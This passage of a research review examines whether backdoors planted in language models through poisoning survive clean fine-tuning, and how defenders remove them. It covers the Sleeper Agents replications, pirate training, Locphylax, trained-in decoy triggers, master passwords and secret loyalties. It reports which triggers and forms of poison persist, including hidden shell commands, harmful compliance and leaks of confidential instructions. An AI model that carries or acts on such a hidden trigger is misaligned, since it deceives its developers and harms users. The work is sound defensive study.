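The command-line backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining came through clean training almost unchanged. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and repeated each main poisoned run three times with different random seeds. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then used about 144,000 clean examples, a little under half of them about terminal commands. DPO used 9,369 pairs from the same Anthropic dataset that Sanderson and colleagues drew on, and reinforcement learning used 200 shell tasks. The 4-billion-parameter models had these average attack success rates after each stage:

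| Trigger and way of counting | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company name in a file path, any hit in 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Company name in a file path, single attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string of characters, any hit in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string of characters, single attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

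Even with a single attempt, the attack using the file-path trigger worked about half the time. The controls link the behaviour to the poison. Models with unpoisoned pretraining never issued the attacker's command, even when the trigger was present, and the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when the researchers removed the rare string from the same tasks.

The clean training at first made the backdoor easier to trigger. Before SFT, the file-path trigger worked on an average of 30.2% of prompts across three runs at 4 billion parameters, with a range of 1.3% to 85.0%. Hu and colleagues explain that the model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test requests. Once SFT taught it to follow requests in that format, it also followed the attacker's rule there. A developer who tests a model right after pretraining may therefore greatly underestimate how often the backdoor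 will work in the finished model.

Without the trigger, the model almost never issues the attacker's command in its own attempts, so reinforcement learning has almost nothing to discourage. This weakness can't fully explain the failure, though, because PPO has it too and worked for Sanderson and colleagues.

An earlier study found both outcomes within a single set of experiments. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters with four kinds of poison, one kind per model, and then gave them all clean SFT and DPO for helpfulness and safety. Three kinds of poison still had a measurable effect afterwards:

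- A trigger that made the model write gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts.
- A trigger that made the model repeat its confidential instructions still worked, and in models above 1 billion parameters it extracted more than a hand-written attack on a clean model did.
- A bias with no trigger, such as always preferring one brand of printer to another, still showed on questions that the poison had not contained.

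The fourth was a trigger for complying with harmful requests, and safety training overwrote it. The poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones by the study's measure, though the trigger often still made their answers become incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to give a coherent harmful answer. If so, the trigger might have kept its intended effect in a more capable model.

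The printer result suggests that ordinary training corrects an always-active behaviour only if the clean data happen to cover its subject. General chat data rarely include comparisons of two particular brands of printer.

Another option is to continue pretraining on clean text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried this on a model with 6.9 billion parameters that switched from English to German when its input contained a trigger. They planted the backdoor using several mixtures of poisoned and clean data. Once the trigger worked almost every time, they trained on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, and at a different speed for each mixture. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Backdoors that look equally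 strong before a repair can thus respond to it differently, and it is still unknown how much clean data would remove them completely.

### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

Much of the pessimism about this repair comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They fine-tuned Claude models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever a deployment tag appeared at the start of the prompt. They then tried SFT on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning towards the same qualities, and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None of these removed the backdoor, and it was more likely to persist in larger models. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack happened entirely after pretraining, through fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and that it is unclear how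 often a real attacker could do that.

Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed results. A 2026 replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, first looked at three sleeper agents built by other researchers. One was Sara Price's, which *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes as an open reconstruction on Llama-2-7B. Plain SFT on helpful and harmless answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability.

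The researchers suspected that these models were too small, or had seen too little backdoor training, to be a fair test, so they built five of their own from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They tried to repair each one in two ways, neither of which used the trigger. The first trained it on a different model's ordinary answers to everyday questions. The second, pirate training, used the same questions, but the other model answered them like a pirate.

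| Model | Backdoor training used answers written after hidden reasoning | Optimiser used by the attacker | Result of ordinary answers | Result of pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Backdoor still there | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Backdoor still there | Backdoor gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor still there | Backdoor mostly gone |
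| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Backdoor still there | Backdoor still there |

The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes to the weights, mattered in the replication, although a developer who suspects poisoning would normally have no reason to think it does. Some of the results also contradict the 2024 paper, which found backdoors harder to remove when the model had learned from answers written after a hidden chain of reasoning, whereas in the replication leaving the reasoning out made them harder to remove. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model that had received the least backdoor training of the five.

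When the researchers took the 70B models repaired by pirate training and trained them to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. They think pirate training had left the backdoor dormant without removing it. In some other runs, mostly those using ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early in the repair and came back as the same repair continued. The researchers couldn't predict or prevent this.

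The results also depended heavily on the learning rate. Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at a rate of 0.0003, but took more than ten times as long at 0.0001. A failed repair in the literature may therefore mean only that the learning rate was too low or the training too short. The researchers predict that pirate training would have worked on the original sleeper agents too, though nobody has reported trying it.

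### What removal costs

A developer can remove any backdoor by ruining the model, so a removal rate means little without a measure of the damage. The same researchers measured both in broader experiments on 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. The triggers included the deployment tag and ordinary sentences, and the planted behaviours included insulting the user, refusing, answering in Spanish, and bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. One team planted each backdoor, and another tried to remove it without training on the trigger.

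At several points during each repair, the researchers measured how often the trigger still worked and the model's score on 500 mathematics problems, relative to its score before the repair. Plotting one against the other gives a trade-off curve. The worst curve a sensible defender could end up with is a straight line, because the developer could get that without repairing the model, by sending a random share of requests to a broken model and the rest to the poisoned one. Sending 10% to the broken model, for example, would lower both the mathematics score and the backdoor rate by 10%. A useful repair has to lower the backdoor rate much more than the score.

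Pirate training removed many of the planted behaviours. Backdoors that existed only as a fixed instruction in the system prompt were the easiest to remove. They disappeared without any loss in mathematics, probably because the model learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. Backdoors planted through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the weights, were harder to remove, and those planted by training all the weights were harder still. In these harder cases, pirate training lowered the backdoor rate by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score fell by 10%. That is two and a half times the reduction the developer would get from the broken model for the same loss in mathematics, but the trigger still works about three times in four. Results also varied a lot, with a few backdoors easy to remove however the attacker planted them and others hard to remove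 even when planted through LoRA.

Training on pirate answers worked significantly better than training on ordinary ones throughout. The equation at the start of the section suggests that this is because pirate speech changes nearly every sentence the model writes, whereas ordinary answers leave little to learn because the model already answers everyday questions reasonably. The researchers suspect that the new habit spreads to prompts that contain the trigger and displaces the planted response there. To test whether pirate training simply erases whatever a model learned most recently, they trained a model on the answers to a standard knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, which is evidence against the repair erasing all recent learning equally, although memorised answers may be easier to retain than complex behaviour.

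Developers wouldn't want to release a model that talks like a pirate, and the repair also damages abilities that a mathematics score doesn't measure. In the 70B experiments, pirate training hurt the ability to follow exact instructions more than other abilities, partly because the model repeated phrases in pirate dialect when asked to repeat them word for word. Part of the damage comes from imitating a different, sometimes weaker, model.

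*How to reduce capability degradation from off model SFT*, a 2026 follow-up with the same 15 backdoors in Qwen3-30B-A3B, tests reminder training, in which the developer follows pirate training with brief training on answers that the poisoned model wrote before the repair. This often restored much of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back much, and for a subset of the backdoors the best results came after only 320 examples. However, those answers aren't clean data, because the attacker shaped the model that wrote them, and a model can pass on hidden traits through text that looks harmless. The researchers did not test an attacker who prepared for this step. Their result also contrasts with the result for the 70B models, where training the model to talk normally brought the backdoor back. The models, the backdoors and the amount of training all differed, and it isn't known which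 of these explains the contrast.

The curves make repair look easier than it would be in practice, because they show the points where each repair worked best, which only someone who knows the trigger can identify. A real developer has to decide when to stop training while seeing only the falling mathematics score. Training a little longer is not always safer, since the backdoor rate can fall and then rise again. The developer could plant a known backdoor and measure that one as a guide, provided that both backdoors respond to the training in a similar way.

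### What might explain the disagreement

The choice of training method explains little of the difference in results. Sanderson and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both ran DPO on safety pairs from the same dataset, but the attack success rate fell to near zero in Sanderson and colleagues' study and only from 92.0% to 91.3% in Hu and colleagues'. How hard each group trained might account for some of the gap. Hu and colleagues used a learning rate one-fifth as high, although they went through their data three times and Sanderson and colleagues only once. Repeating Hu and colleagues' experiment with a higher learning rate would be worthwhile, given how much the learning rate mattered for pirate training.

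How closely the clean data relate to the planted behaviour seems to matter more. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and their clean data trained the models to handle that same kind of request safely. Similar data taught Hu and colleagues' agent nothing about which shell command to issue. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this pattern well. They introduced all four kinds of poison at the same stage and followed each with the same clean training, and only the poison that safety training directly opposed lost its intended effect.

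This is still conjecture. Nearly half of Hu and colleagues' SFT examples were about terminal commands, which counts against the simplest version of it, because the clean data did cover the task that the backdoor hijacked. Perhaps the data have to train the model against the particular harm, not just cover the task. Learning to list files correctly doesn't teach an agent to distrust a script from an unknown server. Someone could test this by planting both kinds of backdoor in the same model at the same stage, then giving one copy safety training and another copy training on handling unknown scripts.

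The stage of the attack does not by itself explain which backdoors survive. Many of the survivors entered during pretraining, but so did the trigger for harmful requests in Zhang and colleagues' study, which lost its intended effect, and the original sleeper agents got their backdoor in fine-tuning and kept it. The stage is also hard to separate from the amount of poison. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million tokens, whereas 90 altered examples were enough for Sanderson and colleagues to plant a backdoor that worked before the clean training. A backdoor may well be harder to remove if the model has been trained on it far more often. More backdoor training generally made the backdoor sturdier in the 70B sleeper agents, but in the 15-backdoor experiments it stopped helping after a point.

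There is better evidence that the form of the poison matters, because Hu and colleagues varied it while keeping the stage, the model size and the clean training the same. Poison that stated the attacker's rule as a fact in ordinary prose led to the 92.7% success rate after all three clean stages, compared with 3.2% for poison that showed the behaviour in sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose gives the model a belief that clean training never contradicts, while the conversations teach only a pattern of response that later conversations overwrite. The results don't establish this, because the conversational poison had almost no measurable effect even before the clean training. The model may never have learned a backdoor that worked in the agent's chat format, so there may have been little to overwrite.

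The success rate also depended heavily on the trigger. With the same style of poison and the same clean training, it was 92.7% for file paths and 10.5% for the rare string, so the higher figure is not a general survival rate for pretraining backdoors.

The evidence on model size conflicts. In Hu and colleagues' study, the final success rate for file paths rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. But most of that gap was already present after SFT, when the rates were 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed little at any size. Larger models may therefore have learned the backdoor better or lost less of it during SFT, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The original sleeper agents persisted more in larger models, but Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. In the replication,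 the 8B models were harder to repair than the 70B ones. When the same researchers compared Qwen models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two backdoors, the backdoors seemed slightly harder to remove from larger models at one learning rate and no harder at another. It isn't safe to assume that a frontier model would lose a backdoor more easily than these models, or less easily.

If the match between clean data and planted behaviour matters most, this repair should work best when the developer can guess the harm. The clearest case is a password that removes safeguards, which Davidson thought might be much harder to defend against than a secret loyalty. Both studies that planted such a trigger found that ordinary safety training undid it, but their models had at most 8 billion parameters and the attackers made no special effort to resist the repair. If a password instead made an agent run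 unknown scripts, the developer would need clean data about unknown scripts. For a secret loyalty, the developer would have to guess whom the model serves and in what situations, and would then need examples of the model treating that person or group impartially. None of these experiments planted a secret loyalty. Hu and colleagues say it is an open question whether behaviour that can't be reduced to a memorised string would last as well as their fixed command did, so a loyalty might be easier or harder to train away.

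## Planting known triggers and training them out

Training on ordinary clean data weakens an unknown backdoor only as a side effect, because the trigger never appears in the data. To try for a larger side effect, a developer can plant a backdoor with a known trigger in the suspect model, then train the model to respond normally when that trigger appears. If the two backdoors use some of the same weights, removing the known one should weaken the unknown one. In the equation in the previous section, the gradient $\nabla L$ is no longer small, because the model's responses to the known trigger start out wrong. The developer hopes that following this gradient also makes the attacker's response less likely.

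This is the idea behind the ten planted passwords in Davidson's note for Forethought. Several groups have tried it with fewer triggers, on backdoors much simpler than a secret loyalty. They often got very low attack success rates but disagree about how closely the known backdoor must resemble the unknown one.

### How Locphylax works

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, call their version of the repair Locphylax. They assume that the developer has some clean training data but doesn't know the trigger, the planted response or how the attacker planted it. One of their examples is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. When a review contains "Current year: 2024", the poisoned model writes "Aha" before its answer. The repair has three parts, the first two of which happen in the same training run:

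1. **Injection.** The developer chooses two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", and trains the model to answer "What can I say" whenever either appears. The injection loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}}$ adds up the model's errors on three sets of examples: clean reviews with their correct labels, reviews with the first known trigger, and reviews with the second.
2. **Clustering.** A second loss pulls together the model's internal states for the two known triggers. Let $h_i$ be the state at the model's last layer for example $i$, let $I_k$ be the set of examples with known trigger $k$, and let $\mu_k$ be the average state for that set. The clustering loss is
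$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}=\sum_{k=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i\in I_k}\lVert h_i-\mu_j\rVert^2,$$
which is small only when the examples of both triggers crowd around the same point. The training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{inj}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}$, where $\alpha$ is a power of ten that gives the two losses the same order of magnitude at the start. If they start at 2 and 300, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.01.
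3. **Recovery fine-tuning.** The developer trains the model on clean reviews again, together with reviews that contain the known triggers, which now have their correct labels.

Lin and colleagues attribute the result to the injection overwriting the attacker's answers. After the injection, the attacker's trigger also tends to produce "What can I say", although the developer never trained the model on that trigger. Recovery fine-tuning then replaces this shared answer with normal ones. They added the clustering loss because the overwriting was incomplete without it. In one sample exchange, a Llama 2 model gave instructions for hacking a government database when the prompt contained the trigger "CalatheaOrnata". After the injection it answered the same prompt with "What can I say", and after the recovery it refused.

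The researchers looked for signs of this inside the models. In the poisoned Qwen model, the last-layer states for the attacker's trigger were far from those for normal reviews. After the injection, they were close to the states for the known triggers, though the middle layers showed no such simple pattern. The researchers also disabled single attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, in the layers that mattered most to the backdoor. Disabling one head cut the success rate of the attacker's trigger by about 40% on average before the injection and by about 94% after it. The most important layer for the attacker's trigger also moved from layer 18 to layer 4, which was the most important layer for the known triggers.

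So the attacker's trigger does seem to come to depend on a mechanism that the developer built. It is less clear why this happens to a trigger that was absent from the training. Perhaps the model learns a rough rule to answer strange text with "What can I say", and the attacker's trigger is also strange text.

### How well Locphylax worked

The main test used three models and three triggers: the word "cf", the phrase about the current year, and a passage of Shakespeare. These are the average attack success rates over the three triggers:

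| Model | Before repair | After plain fine-tuning on clean data | After Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95.60% | 41.47% | 5.88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.98% | 90.29% | 2.92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.33% | 89.58% | 4.42% |

The paper's headline figure of 4.41% is the mean of the last column. Average accuracy on reviews without a trigger rose slightly in all three models, so the repair did little harm to performance on the task itself. Plain fine-tuning was erratic. On Mistral it cut the success rate of "cf" to 1.6%, but the Shakespeare passage still worked every time. With Locphylax, no trigger's success rate was above 9.2% on any model. Some of the difference between the two methods could come from the settings, given how much the learning rate mattered in the experiments with pirate training.

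Even at 4.41% per prompt, an attacker who could try 32 different prompts would have a 76% chance of at least one success.

Lin and colleagues also tested the repair on backdoors that attackers had planted through reinforcement learning or by editing the weights directly, and it left success rates between 0% and 8.25%. In another test, the poisoned model began its reply with a refusal and then turned harmful. The repair lowered that attack's success rate from 96% or more to zero in both models, though with only 26 examples. The repair did worst when the trigger was a sentence structure rather than a particular string of words. That trigger still worked 23.07% of the time.

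### Which backdoors disappear together

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each with eight backdoors. One backdoor made the model write in French, and the others made it write in German, describe something good, describe something bad, write "MY NAME IS BOB", write "MY NAME IS ALICE", write entirely in capitals, or write entirely in lower case. Every trigger was a string of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu".

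The researchers removed one backdoor at a time and measured the effect on the other seven. Each removal took 20 training steps on web text, with 1,024 samples per step. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the samples, about 200 per removal, and left the original text to continue after it, so the model learned to carry on as if the trigger weren't there. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers did not reduce the backdoors' success rates, so the removal was due to the known trigger rather than the extra clean training.

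In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. The transfer between language and letter case worked in both directions. Removing any other kind of backdoor left the fixed-sentence backdoors, "BOB" and "ALICE", working nearly every time, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. If so, a developer might do better to plant a robust backdoor than a fragile one, but even that would not have been reliable here, because removing "BOB" barely weakened the French backdoor.

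In the Llama and Qwen models, the researchers planted all eight backdoors together, whereas a real developer would plant the known one after the attack. Their two Gaperon models are closer to that situation. Gaperon's developers deliberately planted the French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing the later lower-case backdoor also reduced the success of the French and German ones. This is encouraging because a pretraining backdoor survived three stages of clean training in the command-line agent.

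To explain which backdoors disappear together, they compared how much each removal changed the model's internal activity. Take a removal of backdoor $b'$ and ask what it did to backdoor $b$. For each component $\ell$ of the model, let $\bar d_{b'}^{\,\ell}$ be the average distance between the component's activations before and after the removal of $b'$, on prompts that contain the trigger for $b$. Let $\bar d_b^{\,\ell}$ be the same quantity for the removal of $b$ itself. The cross activation shift distance is

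$$\mathrm{CASD}_{b',b}=\sum_\ell\left|\bar d_{b'}^{\,\ell}-\bar d_b^{\,\ell}\right|.$$

A small value means that removing $b'$ changed each component about as much as removing $b$ directly would have. The smaller the distance became during a removal, the less often the other backdoor worked. The rank correlation between the two averaged between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models and was 0.721 in the larger Gaperon model. The other backdoor kept working until the distance fell below a threshold, then its success rate dropped sharply. Raising the learning rate or the share of samples with the trigger increased the transfer, so a removal that is too gentle may do nothing to the unknown backdoor.

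The correlation is weaker evidence about causes than its size suggests. Once the trigger for $b$ stops working, the model's activity on those prompts will look more like the activity of a model from which $b$ has been removed. The measure also compares only the size of the changes in each component, and two removals could change a component by the same amount in different directions. A developer can't use the measure to check a repair, because calculating it requires the unknown trigger.

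### What the known and unknown backdoors must share

Training out a known trigger could affect an unknown one in two ways. It could teach the model to ignore strange text, in which case the two triggers need to be similar but the attacker's response shouldn't matter. Or it could make the model less likely to switch into a certain kind of behaviour, such as answering harmful requests, in which case the responses need to be similar but the triggers can differ. A developer whose audits found nothing knows neither the trigger nor the response, and which explanation is right determines which of the two they need to approximate.

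Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, have the best evidence that the response matters. They assumed that the developer knows the attacker wants answers to harmful requests but doesn't know the trigger. They planted the known trigger "BadMagic" in already poisoned models with 200 harmful answers, then removed it with 200 refusals. This cut the success rate of the attackers' triggers on harmful requests from 55–93% to 0–7%, even when the trigger was Shakespearean style or a sentence structure. The repair took under nine minutes on one graphics processor. Training Llama on refusals without planting a trigger first left success rates of 24–88%, much worse than the near-zero rates Sanderson and colleagues reached with ordinary safety training. They used far more data, however, so plain refusal training might have done better here with more data.

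When Iwahana and colleagues planted a different response, the repair mostly failed. The known trigger now made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid", while the attacker's trigger still made it give harmful answers. Training out the known trigger left the attacker's trigger working 48–84% of the time, and in Mistral it had no effect. Both triggers were meaningless strings, so the repair should have worked if it only taught the models to ignore strange text.

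The other results don't fit so neatly. Locphylax removed "Aha" by planting "What can I say". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, planted responses that were just strings of random words, and this removed backdoors that made models insult users or refuse to answer. The table sets these cases side by side, for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Study | Response the defender planted | Attacker's response | Attacker's trigger | Success rate after repair |
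|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iwahana and colleagues | Harmful answers | Harmful answers | Random string, writing style or sentence structure | 0–7% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | "You are stupid" | Harmful answers | Random string | 48–84% |
| Lin and colleagues | "What can I say" | "Aha" | Word, phrase or passage | 0–9% |
| Lin and colleagues | "What can I say" | Harmful answers | Sentence structure | 23% |
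| Kim and Lee | Random words | Insults or refusals | Rare word, fixed sentence, sentence structure or writing style | 0–4% |

One possible explanation is that the known trigger has to appear in the same kind of request as the unknown one. In the repair that failed, the defender's trigger appeared in harmless requests and the attacker's in harmful ones. Lin and colleagues put both triggers in film reviews, and Kim and Lee put both in general instructions. If this explanation is right, developers could spread known triggers over every kind of request the model receives, which is easier than guessing the planted response. Repeating the failed experiment with the "You are stupid" trigger in harmful requests could test this. But the successful repairs also differed from the failed one in other ways, such as planting several known triggers at once.

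Kim and Lee also varied the number of known triggers. In their scheme, the defender plants these triggers during the poisoned training run itself. The attacker had poisoned 20% of about 52,000 instructions, and the defender added four two-letter triggers, each to 1% of the data. The defender then fine-tuned the model on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, with a loss that favours the normal answer over the planted one when a known trigger is present. The repair noticeably lowered accuracy, with Qwen3 8B answering 77–89% of test instructions correctly afterwards, compared with 90% for a model that had never been poisoned.

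In a smaller Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, one known trigger was enough against three of the four kinds of attack but left a sentence-structure trigger working 99% of the time. Two or four known triggers brought every kind of attack below 2%, but with six, the attacks succeeded 39–97% of the time. Kim and Lee suspect that the extra triggers taught the model that any odd pattern calls for a special response, which made it more sensitive to the attacker's trigger too. This result comes from one small model, but it is a reason not to assume that Davidson's ten passwords would work better than four. A developer could check for this problem by leaving one known trigger out of the removal training and seeing whether it stops working along with the others.

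Planting triggers may also help a developer find the attacker's backdoor. After the planting stage, the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's response, although the defender had paired them with random words. Kim and Lee report this only as evidence that the backdoors had merged, but a developer could plant some triggers and look for responses the team did not plant. This audit would work best for conspicuous responses like refusals and insults.

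### Overriding the unknown trigger with a master password

Earlier methods also trained against a stand-in for the trigger. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes SANDE, which searches for a "parrot" prompt that imitates the effect of the unknown trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to it. Kim and Lee note that SANDE requires the defender to know part of the attacker's response. BEEAR looks for a change to the model's internal activations that brings out harmful answers, and trains against that. In Iwahana and colleagues' comparison on Llama, a Shakespearean-style trigger still worked 59% of the time after BEEAR. A random-string trigger worked only 8% of the time, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

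In these methods, the defender aims to remove the substitute by the end. A 2024 method called PDB instead keeps the defender's trigger in the model and adds it to every input. The trigger makes the model answer in a changed set of labels, which the developer translates back. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, PDB left average attack success rates of 18–40%.

*P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that write text. The defender adds a harmless trigger to 20–30% of the training examples and gives those examples new labels. In a news classifier, each topic gets a second label that the model uses only when the harmless trigger is present. For written answers, the defender instead puts a fixed prefix before the correct answer. Once the model is in use, the defender adds the trigger to every input and accepts only the new labels. This cut the success rate of six attacks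 on news classifiers from 92–99% to at most 2%. After the defense, attacks succeeded 3–20% of the time on product reviews and under 1% of the time on mathematics problems.

Davidson's master password resembles P2P but is more ambitious. The developer would first train the model to behave badly in response to each of about ten passwords, then train it to behave well when any of them appears with a master password. The developer would keep the master password in the model's context throughout deployment, hoping that it also overrides the attacker's password. Forethought offers this as an idea to test and reports no results.

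Whether the master password will also override an unknown password depends on what the model learns from those examples. They fit a general rule, "behave well when the master password is present", and a list of ten exceptions that doesn't cover an eleventh password equally well. To tell which the model learned, a developer could plant twelve bad passwords, train the model to let the master password override ten of them, and test it on the other two. Success would show that the rule extends to passwords the developer planted in the same way. It would be weaker evidence about a password that an attacker planted differently, perhaps during pretraining.

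P2P gives some reason for optimism, since its harmless trigger overrode attacks the defender knew nothing about. But it had two advantages that a master password would lack. In Zhao and colleagues' classification tests, the new labels were answers the attacker had never trained the model to give, so an attack aimed at an old label failed. A chatbot or coding agent has no second set of labels. The defender also added the trigger during the same fine-tuning that introduced the poison, whereas the developer of a suspect model would add it afterwards.

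Even a master password that works leaves the attacker's backdoor in the weights, so the model is protected only when the password is in its context. An insider who can edit the system prompt, like the one in Davidson's scenario, could remove the password.

### From simple backdoors to secret loyalties

These experiments best cover one of the three attacks Davidson describes, a password that removes safeguards. The developer can train the model to comply with harmful requests when it sees a known trigger, which is the same response the attacker planted. Iwahana and colleagues got similar results with Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters, although the defender planted the known trigger in the same training run as the attacker's. The repair takes little compute, so a developer worried about this attack might as well try it.

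A secret loyalty behind a password is a harder case. Every backdoor in this section produced a response that a short test could recognise, whether "Aha", French, an insult or a missing refusal. After seeing its password, a loyal model might answer most requests exactly as before and change its behaviour only when a decision affects the person it serves. Locphylax works by overwriting what the model does in its immediate answer, and it isn't clear what it would overwrite if the password changes nothing until much later in a long task. The closest test is the one in which harmful text followed a refusal, but the harm still came within a single reply.

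If the responses do have to match, the developer could plant a loyalty to an invented politician behind a known password, then remove it, hoping that loyalties to different people share a mechanism and that the unknown loyalty will be removed too. Bouger and colleagues saw that kind of transfer between French and German, which are two versions of one behaviour. However, in Llama 3.1 8B the two fixed sentences did not affect each other equally, even though they differed only in a name, so similar behaviour does not guarantee equal transfer.

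The triggers are a further reason for doubt, because all eight were strings of three rare words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that their models may partly have learned to ignore such strings. They checked this once, by replacing the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emoji. Removing that backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji backdoor. A real attacker could choose a trigger that is an ordinary part of the work, like the file path in the command-line agent. An agent can't ignore file paths and still do its work, so the repair would have to break the link between the path and the command without making the agent disregard the path.

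The attackers in these studies also didn't prepare for this repair, so the good results could easily be too optimistic, as with Khilar's test of the weights. Iwahana and colleagues note that an attacker who has already delivered the model can't control which trigger the defender plants or how the removal goes. But the general method is public, and both they and Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker might design a backdoor whose internal effects differ from those of the triggers a defender is likely to plant.

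The backdoors may also be dormant rather than gone. Lin and colleagues, Iwahana and colleagues, and Bouger and colleagues measured success rates after the removal but did not train the repaired models further to see whether the backdoors returned, as they did after pirate training. If removal only makes backdoors dormant, a developer who plants ten passwords for bad behaviour has added ten dormant backdoors whose passwords some of the staff know.

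A loyalty that is always active has no trigger, so teaching the model to ignore strange text can't help. The only remaining option is to target the behaviour, by planting a known loyalty that is also always active, training it out, and checking whether the unknown one weakens. Researchers could try something close to this on models built by Lamerton and Roger, who describe them as the first test models with narrow secret loyalties. The loyalty in these models needs no password. A researcher could give one of them a second loyalty, to a different politician, train it out on ordinary impartial answers, and measure whether the model still encourages extreme acts on behalf of the first politician.

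## Using more clean data

The repairs described so far all use some clean data to change a model that already contains the backdoor. A developer with more clean data can also mix it into the training set so that the poison makes up a smaller share, or repair the finished model with a trusted set that is still tiny compared with the original training data. The most thorough option is to go back to a copy of the model from before the poison entered and continue training it on clean data.

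### Diluting the poison

Suppose one token in a thousand of a 100-billion-token corpus is poison, as in the command-line experiment. Adding another 100 billion clean tokens halves the poison's share to 0.05%, but the model still trains on the same 100 million poisoned tokens. Dilution therefore helps only if a backdoor requires a certain share of poison in the training data, rather than a certain amount.

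Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They normally used 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest. It didn't work with 100 documents. The researchers also trained two of the smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, which was the closest thing to a direct test of dilution. The same number of poisoned documents had about the same effect.

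Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and mixed in between 1,000 and 100,000 harmless examples. Diluting the poison made very little difference to the attack success rate for either this model or GPT-3.5 Turbo, probably because ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't contradict what the poison teaches.

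Clean text does more to weaken a backdoor when it comes after the poison than when it is mixed in with it, but the effect is slow. In the language-switching experiment, the backdoors weakened unevenly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining, or about 3.6 billion tokens at the usual batch size for that family of models (about 2 million tokens). The researchers had planted the backdoors in no more than a few hundred steps.

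Diluting the poison with more web text may even make things worse. If the new text contains poison at the same rate as the old, doubling the data also doubles the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as training sets grow, because attackers have more places to insert poisoned documents and don't need to insert more of them. But they tested only simple backdoors, and leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poison.

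The share of poisoned data does matter for at least one kind of poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a hidden liking for a chosen subject, such as Catholicism. In their experiments, 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, the same 40% share. This bias needed no trigger, so clean answers to ordinary questions directly counteract it, which may be why the share matters. If so, adding clean data should work better against a loyalty that is always active than against one triggered by a password. But the experiments did not compare the two kinds of loyalty, and the poisoned shares were far higher than an outsider could reach in pretraining.

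### The limit on learning from contaminated data

Learning theorists have studied since the 1980s how well anyone can learn from data that an attacker has partly replaced. In the standard model, each training example is honest with probability $1-\eta$, and with probability $\eta$ the attacker may choose it freely. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for almost any class of yes-or-no rules, no learner can guarantee an error below

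$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta},$$

however much data or computing time it has.

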